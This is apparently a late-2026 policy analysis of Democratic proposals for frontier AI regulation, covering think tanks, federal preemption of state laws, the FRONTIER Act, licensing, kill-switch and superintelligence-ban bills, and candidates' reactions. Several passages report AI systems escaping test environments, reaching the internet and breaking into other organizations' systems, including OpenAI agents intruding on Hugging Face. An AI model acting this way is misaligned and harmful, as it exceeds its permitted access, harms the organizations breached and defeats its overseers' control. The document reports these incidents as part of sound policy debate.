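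The AI Now Institute gives the most direct explanation for distrusting the safety agenda. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, it argues that the interest of governments and philanthropists in extinction risk brought officials closer to the technology companies. Most safety efforts were voluntary and led by industry. The paper's example is Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and worked with the American and British AI safety institutes on how to test models.

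That was a fair description of federal policy through 2024, but it fits newer proposals less well because the state laws and the FRONTIER Act are binding. The description is also relevant to Third Way's plan, because the American institute that AI Now criticized has become CAISI. AI Now's worry is nearly the same as Sexton's warning about rubber stamps, and rules on who may set the tests and who pays the testers would address both.

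AI Now Institute prioritizes other issues. Its *Research Areas* lists safety and security as one of ten subjects, along with labor, climate, and markets and competition. *A Roadmap for Action*, also from AI Now, calls for worker organizing, campaigns against the ways AI companies hurt ordinary people, and a "zero-trust" policy agenda. A 2023 framework with that name, which AI Now wrote with two other advocacy groups, would make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. Applied to a frontier model, that rule could be as strict as Sexton's.

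The priorities of Data & Society, Janet Haven's institute, reflect how it does research. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its researchers worked with communities in Atlanta, western Pennsylvania, Virginia and California to document AI's effects on work, mental health and the environment. The institute sees this research as a corrective to "hype and industry PR." Such fieldwork is suited to studying what a data center has done to a town, not to predicting whether next year's model will help someone make a pathogen.

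After the midterms, Data & Society published an agenda for the incoming Congress. Haven describes its vision as centered on public science and protections for people. She wants Congress to use public spending and new legal authorities as well as regulation, and wants the United States to help set international AI standards.

### A forum for 2028

Alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations started the American Innovation Policy Forum in July 2026 to define a center-left position on AI before the 2028 election. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. According to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*, the forum planned to hold listening sessions around the country and turn what it heard into recommendations. Its fellows, advised by former senior officials, would start presenting the recommendations to lawmakers in the fall.

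Roark wants a national framework for AI regulation in general, but his example at the launch was a data center in Utah. Its backers proposed it the same month the governor was asking residents to save water, and the project was later scaled back. Listening sessions are a good way to learn about problems like this because residents know their own water supply. But residents generally don't know how well a model can hack, so the forum's advisers would have to raise catastrophic risk themselves.

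### The proposals compared

The table also covers three think tanks with a narrower record on AI. The Searchlight Institute is a centrist group that former Senate aide Adam Jentleson started in 2025. The Economic Policy Institute, which is close to unions, helped lead the 2026 workers' letter to Congress. The Roosevelt Institute is progressive and works mainly on economic policy. A "not checked" entry does not mean an organization has no position.

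| Organization | Binding tests or audits for frontier models | Liability | Preemption | Data centers | Jobs and taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Federal requirements, with a temporary power to restrict a model | Not in its August 2026 article | Not in its August 2026 article | Says frontier rules alone won't settle public anger | Sectoral bargaining |
| Third Way | Mandatory review before release | Not in its August 2026 memo | Not in its August 2026 memo | Not in its August 2026 memo | Not in its August 2026 memo |
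| PPI | Not checked | Not checked | Three-year pause on state AI laws (2025) | Not checked | Expected no collapse in jobs (2025) |
| Searchlight | Lighter AI regulation | Not checked | Not checked | Defends construction | Not checked |
| Roosevelt Institute | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Economic Policy Institute | Not checked | Not checked | Warned against a rigid national framework | Not checked | Workers at the center of federal AI law |
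| AI Now | "Zero-trust" agenda | Not checked | Opposes it | State and local limits on expansion | Worker organizing |
| Data & Society | Steps against catastrophic risk, with no specific test | Not checked | Opposes a ban on state AI rules | Doubts that they bring prosperity | Not checked |
| American Innovation Policy Forum | No proposal at launch | No proposal at launch | No proposal at launch | No proposal at launch | No proposal at launch |

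AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues that a town that limits data centers also needs rules for the AI that runs in them, or the buildings may serve employers and landlords who use AI against residents. Data & Society objects to data centers on economic grounds. Its *Our Year in Review* quotes its researchers Tamara Kneese and Maia Woluchem asking who will be hurt if these speculative projects fail.

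### Who pays for the think tanks

Searchlight is the clearest case in which a think tank's position matches a backer's financial interest. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026), which carried an investigation by the news outlet The Lever, reported that Searchlight's previously undisclosed board included Simone Coxe, a major Democratic donor with a stake in Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI data centers use. Jacobin is a socialist magazine critical of centrist Democrats, but Coxe's stake is relevant regardless of who reports it.

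A board member usually has more influence than an ordinary donor, because boards choose and dismiss directors. But people also join the boards of groups they already agree with, and Jentleson might have defended data centers without Coxe. Her Nvidia stake explains Searchlight's position on data centers better than its position on safety rules, because a national moratorium would cut Nvidia's sales, while an annual audit of OpenAI would hardly affect them.

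There is less information about the other groups' funding. Conner's article thanks CAP's "many generous supporters" without naming them, and Sexton's memo names no funders. Axios did not report who was paying for the American Innovation Policy Forum. Data & Society says it refuses money that would affect its ability to work without outside interference, but that statement does not name its donors.

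One case cannot show whether think tanks' funding is generally related to their positions. Dated donor lists would help show whether a think tank changed its position after a large gift or had already taken it before the gift.

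## One federal standard or fifty state laws

The Progressive Policy Institute's proposed pause on state AI laws was a form of preemption. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides a state rule if the two conflict or if Congress bars states from regulating the subject. Congress can set a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, and let states require more. It can set a ceiling, so that no state may require more of a company than federal law does. It can also forbid state rules without writing any of its own, as it did with airline fares in 1978.

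In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to forbid state AI laws without writing federal ones, and Democrats opposed the effort almost unanimously. In 2026 the proposals began to include federal rules, and Democrats had to decide how much state power to give up in exchange.

### The ten-year ban

The House passed the ban in May 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the ban as covering state laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Those words could cover laws on frontier safety, hiring software and deepfakes, which gave groups that agreed on little else a common reason to object. The Senate Commerce Committee tied the ban to federal funding, so a state could keep its laws if it gave up the money. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, warned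 in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) that states would lose their safeguards and get no federal ones in return.

State officials and advocacy groups mostly wrote their own letters. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed one in May, and 260 legislators from all 50 states signed another in June. Seventeen Republican governors also wrote, and the progressive group Demand Progress collected signatures from more than 100 organizations. The attorneys general probably mattered most to wavering senators, because many of the advocacy groups would have opposed Trump's bill anyway. In 2026, unions and safety groups both signed the workers' letter that forty organizations sent to Congress.

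Negotiators cut the ban to five years, but the deal fell apart, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That count exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost. The vote also doesn't show what Democrats would accept in exchange for federal rules, since the ban didn't include any.

Supporters tried again that fall with the annual defense bill, and 36 attorneys general signed a letter against them. That attempt failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

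### Trump's order and the White House framework

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and agencies to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous." The order made exceptions for child safety, data-center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

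A president can't preempt state law just by signing an order. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for a state law to conflict with. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement treating laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt them.

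The lawsuits may still have influenced Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's law on automated decisions, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder version based on notice. The suits may only have sped up changes that Governor Polis had wanted since 2024. Other states kept passing AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in May despite an industry request for a veto, and Illinois passed its frontier law.

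In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the order could not do. Its framework said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and should not penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep their general laws against fraud and their say over where data centers go.

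Lawmakers in states with AI laws objected to the plan, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that it conflicted with laws in both Republican and Democratic states. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block any federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to the consulting firm Tech Jacks Solutions. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote a bill that would set a federal floor and allow stronger state protections, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

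### The trade that divided Democrats

The June 2026 draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena reported that the draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarks.

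Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized its preemption clause, according to Hendrix. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO called "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers unacceptable. Some opponents liked the draft's safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal frontier safety framework so far but thought that, as written, its preemption clause made it worse than nothing.

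Ted Lieu rejected the draft too, although he has long wanted a national law. In January he asked the White House and the industry whether they wanted AI regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress, according to Axios. By November he was asking about 50 states. His argument is partly a threat, because companies that fear dozens of state laws have a reason to accept one federal law. The threat works only while states can pass such laws, so Lieu would weaken his position if he agreed to ban them before Congress had written good rules.

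In December 2025 Representative Ted Lieu said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard." By November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he would reject any bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards, and he was drafting one that would make those standards a minimum. House Democrats elected him caucus chair that month, their fourth-ranking post, so he will help decide which bill they pursue.

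Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants clear standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork," according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a cyberattack that uses one won't be confined to a single state.

Most of the industry's evidence about the patchwork of state laws concerns AI laws other than frontier safety laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumption that state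 laws slow adoption.

Matt Schruers, the association's president, gave a better example at a December panel, where he said that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict keeping the personal information needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But that conflict concerns online safety, which the FRONTIER Act would largely leave to the states. Only three states have frontier laws, and they share most of their definitions.

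Defenders of state power doubt that Congress will keep a federal law up to date. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that state lawmakers had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the June draft would impose "a federal ceiling" on them, according to MacKenzie. Scott Wiener objects less to a national rule. He told a conference in February that SB 53 would make a good one, but called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and also stop the states from acting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

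### What the FRONTIER Act would override

The FRONTIER Act would preempt some state law, but less than the June draft would have. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, states could not adopt or enforce rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children, and rules for their own purchases. The preemption has no end date.

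California's No Robo Bosses law would survive this bill because it regulates employers. Unions and harms groups therefore have less at stake than they did in the ten-year ban, while safety groups could lose the laws they worked hardest to pass.

The bill doesn't define "new." A company could argue that the word covers any duty beyond the federal ones, which would stop California from enforcing parts of a law already in effect. California could reply that it covers only duties adopted after the federal act. According to Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, Anthropic wants courts to read preemption narrowly and resolve ambiguity "in favor of preserving state authority." The FRONTIER Act contains no such instruction.

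A state could apparently still impose liability for harm, protect whistleblowers and ban the release of unreasonably risky models, as New York's bill would have done before Governor Hochul removed the ban, because none of these is among the three subjects. A state probably could not set up a licensing agency, because the audit clause covers any outside approval that a developer needs before release.

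The incident clause may reach further than its sponsors intended. It covers safety incidents involving any AI model, and a "developer" is anyone who builds or owns a model of any size. If a hospital built its own AI software to detect infections, a state might be unable to use an AI-specific law to require reports of the software's failures, and the federal bill would not require them either. A general law on medical errors should still apply, but Just Security warns that courts may interpret a test based on "generally applicable" laws in ways legislators did not expect.

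State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law by suing developers that violate their reporting or audit duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop. Until 2029 the U.S. attorney general will be someone Trump chose, who could stop a strong state case by filing a weak federal one.

### One developer under each plan

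Suppose a company earned $1 billion last year and spent $4 billion on AI development over three years. It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and sells it in California, New York and Illinois. All three states would treat the company as a large developer. The FRONTIER Act would too, but the company is too small for the act to require continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. The ten-year ban would have freed the company from all three state laws and given it no federal duties.

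The table shows what the company would owe from 2028 under the other plans. The entries for the FRONTIER Act assume that courts read "new" broadly.

| | State laws only | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's proposed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | All three states | Federal | Federal | Federal, plus stronger state rules |
| Incident report | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or sooner if a state says so |
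| Outside audit | Yearly, in Illinois | Every six months | Yearly | Yearly, plus stronger state rules |
| Ownership filing | New York and Illinois | None | Federal | Federal, plus stronger state rules |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | Federal | State laws only | State laws at least |
| Stricter reporting rule that New York adds later | Applies | Barred for three years if it regulates development | Barred | Applies |

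Suppose the company loses control of its model, someone is injured, and the company reports the incident 30 days late. If each state treated the delay as one first violation, the three states could fine the company up to $3 million in total. The FRONTIER Act counts each day separately, so the maximum would be $30 million. In this case, the federal bill would be stricter than the state laws it would replace, if officials enforced it.

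The FRONTIER Act as introduced would take away New York's power to adopt new rules in response to the next incident. If the state's Department of Financial Services decided after a bad reporting delay that companies must report within 24 hours, it could not impose that requirement.

The preemption could also leave a gap at the start. It has no delayed start date, but the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year after the act became law, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. On the broad reading of "new," the company could go months without having some of these duties under either state or federal law.

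### Whether a floor could become law

On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would change the bill's preemption clause to override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. In July she had praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard," so the change was a large concession to its critics. She has not yet released the new text.

A federal law that leaves stronger state laws in place needs to say who decides which law is stronger. Suppose a state requires a report within 24 hours but only after an injury, while federal law allows 72 hours but requires a report even when no one is injured. Each protects the public better in some cases. The simplest answer would be to compare each requirement separately, so that the company had to obey both, but that would create the overlapping rules the industry complains about.

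A federal floor would satisfy Lieu and remove much of the AFL-CIO's objection. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to settle direct conflicts, which is close to a floor. Schruers wants a single rule for the whole country. Some Republicans would divide regulation between Washington and the states by subject. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, told the same panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also objected to a three-year preemption, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which dropped the June draft's three-year limit.

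Companies have little reason to support a federal floor, since they would have to meet both the federal minimum and whatever the states added. Their support matters because a bill needs Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to favor lighter rules. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, similarly said in July that Congress needed a bill that could "get signed into law."

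A veto would be worse for some Democrats than for others. The three state laws would stay in force, and states could keep adding to them, which is roughly what Shuler and Carson want for now. But Trahan would not get the emergency power to stop a dangerous model, which none of the three states has.

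## Tests, a licensing agency or a halt: how far Democrats would go

The emergency power Lori Trahan proposes would go further than any state law, but it would still let companies build and release stronger models until officials find a reason to stop them. Some Democrats would make companies wait for permission, and a few want the most advanced work to end. The table lists the approaches from mildest to strictest.

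| Approach | Who could stop a release | Democrats behind it | How far it had gone by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Only the company | Newsom, Hochul, Wiener | Law in California and New York |
| Required outside testing | Usually the company, after seeing the results | Pritzker, Trahan, Cantwell, Blumenthal | Law in Illinois; federal bills; Cantwell's framework |
| Licensing by a new agency | The agency, by refusing permission | Khanna, El-Sayed, Buttigieg | Statements and a policy framework |
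| Power to pause a model | A cabinet secretary | Trahan, Lieu | Federal bills |
| Halt or ban | Congress, by passing the law | Sanders, Casar, Khanna, Ocasio-Cortez | Federal bill |

State legislators are the only Democrats whose votes have produced frontier safety law. Everyone else in the table has signed or sponsored something, or made a statement.

### From publishing a plan to asking permission

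*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes a "low hanging fruit" group that would start by making the disclosure rules of states such as California and New York federal law. Senator Mark Warner would go a step further. His SAFE AI Act would set up a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models and would ban software meant to bypass their safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

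The testing requirement in a bill from Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley would let the Energy Department learn what a company's model can do. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the department could change that definition only if Congress approved by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

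Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI" in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). That is an exaggeration, because the bill sets no score that a model must reach. But a company could not launch a model until it had complied, so officials who tested slowly could hold up a release without refusing it. The bill could also be a step toward licensing, because it would require the department to plan a permanent oversight system and recommend ways to manage or prevent superintelligence, possibly including nationalization.

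Lawsuits don't fit on the scale from tests to a halt, because a company can release a system without anyone's permission and pays only after someone gets hurt. In 2025 Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois joined Hawley on the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products, so that parents could sue over a chatbot that harmed their child. A company that expected to lose such cases might withdraw a chatbot even if it had passed every audit.

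Ro Khanna and Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, compare the AI agency they want to the agencies that oversee nuclear power and aviation. An aircraft maker can't put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design. The agency can do this because engineers largely agree on the tests. A wing, for example, must hold one and a half times the heaviest load expected in flight. Nobody has an equivalent number for a model's ability to help make a pathogen, so an AI agency would have to invent its tests while companies waited for its decisions.

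Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a much broader agency that would enforce safety testing, protect personal data and promote competition. They include the last two because AI companies depend on cloud services, search engines and data brokers that Congress never properly regulated. Harms groups and safety groups could both support that agency, but it would also have more opponents, since every company that trades in personal data would have a reason to fight it.

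A power to pause is not clearly stricter or looser than a license requirement. A license requirement delays every model, while a pause affects only the few that alarm officials. But officials can also pause a model that is already on sale, or one that a company uses only in-house, which a license to release would not cover.

The pause proposals differ mainly in how bad things must get before officials may act. If a company's AI agents kept escaping their test environment and the company did not fix the problem, Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would let the government pause the model, provided the failure left a catastrophic risk. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Lieu's bill gives officials the least room to abuse the power, but it would also prevent the least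 harm, because they could act only after the damage was done.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and he and Greg Casar introduced the final version on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and the government could force a company to dissolve.

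How far the ban would reach depends on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sanders and Casar, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Chatbots already match people on many written tasks, so that wording might have outlawed products already on sale. The press release for the final version, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that exceeds human abilities in most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

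Crowell & Moring also list more specific criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured computer systems without authorization. Existing models can do both. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Irwin and colleagues, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. If meeting any one of these criteria were enough, the permanent ban would apply to models that companies already have, and the new department would have to supervise their destruction.

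If the bill became law in 2027, Trump would nominate the head of the department whose rules would end the temporary pause. A secretary who shared his views could write weak rules in a few months and let development resume. Senate Democrats could reject the nominee, but the pause would then have no clear end.

AI company employees, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. Khanna and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cosponsored it, though a few weeks earlier neither had been willing to endorse a halt.

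### What possible presidential candidates said in August

Before he had a bill, Sanders called on AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported his call. None embraced the idea, and about half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg. Only Rahm Emanuel answered directly, complaining that a pause needs a plan for using the time.

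Several others did not say directly whether they supported a halt. Khanna said that companies should develop AI according to the principles of Pope Leo's first encyclical. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data-center moratorium and declined to comment on a halt to the technology. Chris Murphy's office sent an essay in which he had dismissed talk of ethical AI as "just whitewash."

Hardly anyone criticized Sanders, so the candidates who gave these answers seem more cautious than opposed. Those who thought a halt was foolish could have said so at little political risk, since Sanders probably won't run. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that the candidates might be waiting for the midterm results, but most of them spoke up much sooner.

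### After Jacob Coxon resigned

By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached the internet during testing and broken into other organizations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had joined Anthropic in May after years at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Within 24 hours at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, had responded to his post by calling for legislation, according to the newsletter The Big Picture (2026).

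The break-ins were better evidence of danger than one man's opinion, yet they had not moved most of the 2028 field in August. Coxon's warning was easier for politicians to use. He said plainly that AI could kill everyone and repeated it on prime-time television, with the election eight weeks away. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower development, which made it politically safer for a cautious governor to do the same.

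That week Khanna asked for a federal agency, criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, oversight hearings and whistleblower protections. Two years earlier he had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which did not require certification. He has since cosponsored the Sanders-Casar bill and plans to introduce one of his own.

JB Pritzker said it was "time to sound the alarm — louder" and called for immediate action from the industry and Washington. He had already signed Illinois's audit law in July, and the statement created no new duty in the state.

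Murphy wrote that a regulatory system could "easily" solve the problem by letting research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us," but he didn't describe the system. His bill with Hawley, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is much narrower and would let victims sue when AI agents hack them.

The day after the resignation, Newsom announced that he was signing two AI bills. The legislature's session had ended in August, so Coxon may have affected the timing of the signatures but not the text. On September 18 Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend safety measures, including outside evaluations and kill switches, by November 16. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that contained both. The deadline left him about seven weeks to call a special session before his term ended. Xavier Becerra, the Democrat running to succeed him, would not say whether he would carry out the recommendations, according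 to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026).

Other possible candidates followed. Buttigieg said on television that AI "of course" threatens humanity and that there had to be a kill switch. Josh Shapiro called for federal rules requiring independent oversight. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a framework for protecting residents, workers and children. At a rally, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs," demand legislation from Congress and lead the world toward an AI treaty, according to Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. Inspectors would probably need either the companies' consent to enter the labs or a new law, which Ossoff could have introduced as a senator.

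The most drastic statements came from Democrats not seen as 2028 presidential contenders. On September 11 Abdul El-Sayed told a town hall in Michigan, "We need to all hit pause." He wanted to stop frontier research, turn AI companies into public benefit corporations, and ban the use of AI to deny medical care or fire a weapon. His later framework would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Miller and Morris reported that after the election Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said stopping advanced AI development and banning superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda from the first day. So far both have only made statements, though Ansari can vote for such measures if they reach the floor, and El-Sayed can once he takes office in January.

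The candidates' posts and press releases suggest that frontier safety is a small part of their interest. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from January 1 to October 15. Among 21 possible candidates, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. The most common technology topics in the releases were data centers and phone bans in schools. The study was commissioned by Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation and would like politicians to see it as a winning issue. The finding about phones doesn't help that case, so there is less reason to doubt it.

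### Whether Democrats have a plan for January

A few days after the midterms, Rogé Karma argued in *The Atlantic* that Democrats "don't actually have a plan to regulate AI" and didn't agree on which problems to solve. Even on data centers, some candidates had attacked electricity bills, others secret deals or tax breaks, and a few had wanted a full moratorium. On other issues, some Democrats worried about mass layoffs, others about deepfakes or children attached to chatbots. He wrote that ideas for AI safety were "all over the place."

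Democrats have more written proposals than Congress could pass. Trahan intends to reintroduce her frontier bill and clarify when companies are liable for what their systems do. Lieu will push his kill switch proposal. Khanna is preparing the Human Control Over AI Act, which would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist and make employees criminally liable for deploying unauthorized systems. Maria Cantwell has a framework for audits before release. Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in November, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. Casar and Sanders said their proposed ban on superintelligence should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

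These proposals have more in common than Karma acknowledges. Trahan, Cantwell, Wiener and Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado all want someone outside the company to check its models. Even the Sanders-Casar bill, which goes furthest, depends on a government process for reviewing them. The politicians disagree about what should happen after a bad result. Trahan's plan would let officials step in, while Khanna would make it a crime to release an uncertified model.

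As Karma says, the Democratic Party has no plan of its own. An unnamed party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, named electricity costs as a priority, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* (2026). His spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers, but didn't say what would be in it. In November Hickenlooper was still asking the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day one plan," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

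Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI to bring the discussion together. Van Hollen liked the idea, but Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders did not endorse it. All three have reasons beyond AI policy for their positions. A new committee would take work from Wyden and from Sanders, who expects to chair the Senate's health and labor committee, and Van Hollen wanted Hickenlooper's vote.

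Disagreement about the main problem also matters less than Karma suggests, because people can vote for the same bill for different reasons. Ocasio-Cortez cosponsored a ban on superintelligence and told her supporters that "the biggest threat to humanity are the tech oligarchs themselves." A bill on electricity rates also doesn't interfere with one on model testing, since different committees write them. But Ansari wants development to stop, while Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants rules that don't undermine innovation, and no single frontier bill can satisfy both.

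Democrats would also need Republican votes. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* that two compromises might be necessary. One is over how easily the government can shut down a model, and the other is over whether a bill should cover only the most extreme risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. Democrats haven't settled either question among themselves, so they would be negotiating with one another as well as with Republicans.

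### What a veto leaves possible

Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, the party would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That seems out of reach for the Sanders-Casar ban. A testing bill has a better chance, since the FRONTIER Act already has Republican sponsors and Ted Cruz said in November that he hoped both parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. But Republicans who would vote for a bill that Trump might sign would not necessarily vote to override his veto.

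Congress overrode Trump once in his first term. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it left in place Section 230, the liability shield for internet companies. Within nine days the House had voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13 to override him, because Republicans wanted the defense bill more than they wanted to please him. An AI testing rule inside a defense bill might survive a veto in the same way, if Republican negotiators did not remove it first. That is a real risk, since attempts to ban state AI laws through the defense bill failed.

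Some measures may become law without a veto override. The National Law Review considers bipartisan bills on children's online safety and AI chip exports the most likely to pass. Congress could also increase funding for the Commerce Department's AI testing center through an ordinary spending bill, which Trump would find harder to veto than a bill creating a new regulator.

Congress can investigate without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A company can ignore a request, but from January Democratic chairs can issue subpoenas. The Senate can ask a federal court to enforce one against a private company. Criminal contempt charges would depend on Trump's Justice Department, so they are less of a threat to a company with friends in the White House. Casar wants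 AI executives to testify under oath, which would make lying a crime. Hearings can't make a company fix a model, though they might reveal incidents that state law doesn't require it to report.

Democrats could also pass a bill knowing that Trump would veto it. Those who called for a kill switch or a halt in September would then have to vote on specific definitions and penalties. Hakeem Jeffries could hold a House vote early in 2027 even if the Senate never took up the bill.

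## How much AI-industry and safety money explains the split

Democrats were divided over frontier AI before large AI super PACs existed. Nine California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, a year before Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, started. The super PACs therefore can't have caused the split, but they might have hardened it by rewarding Democrats who want light rules or frightening those who want strict ones.

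### The networks and their donors

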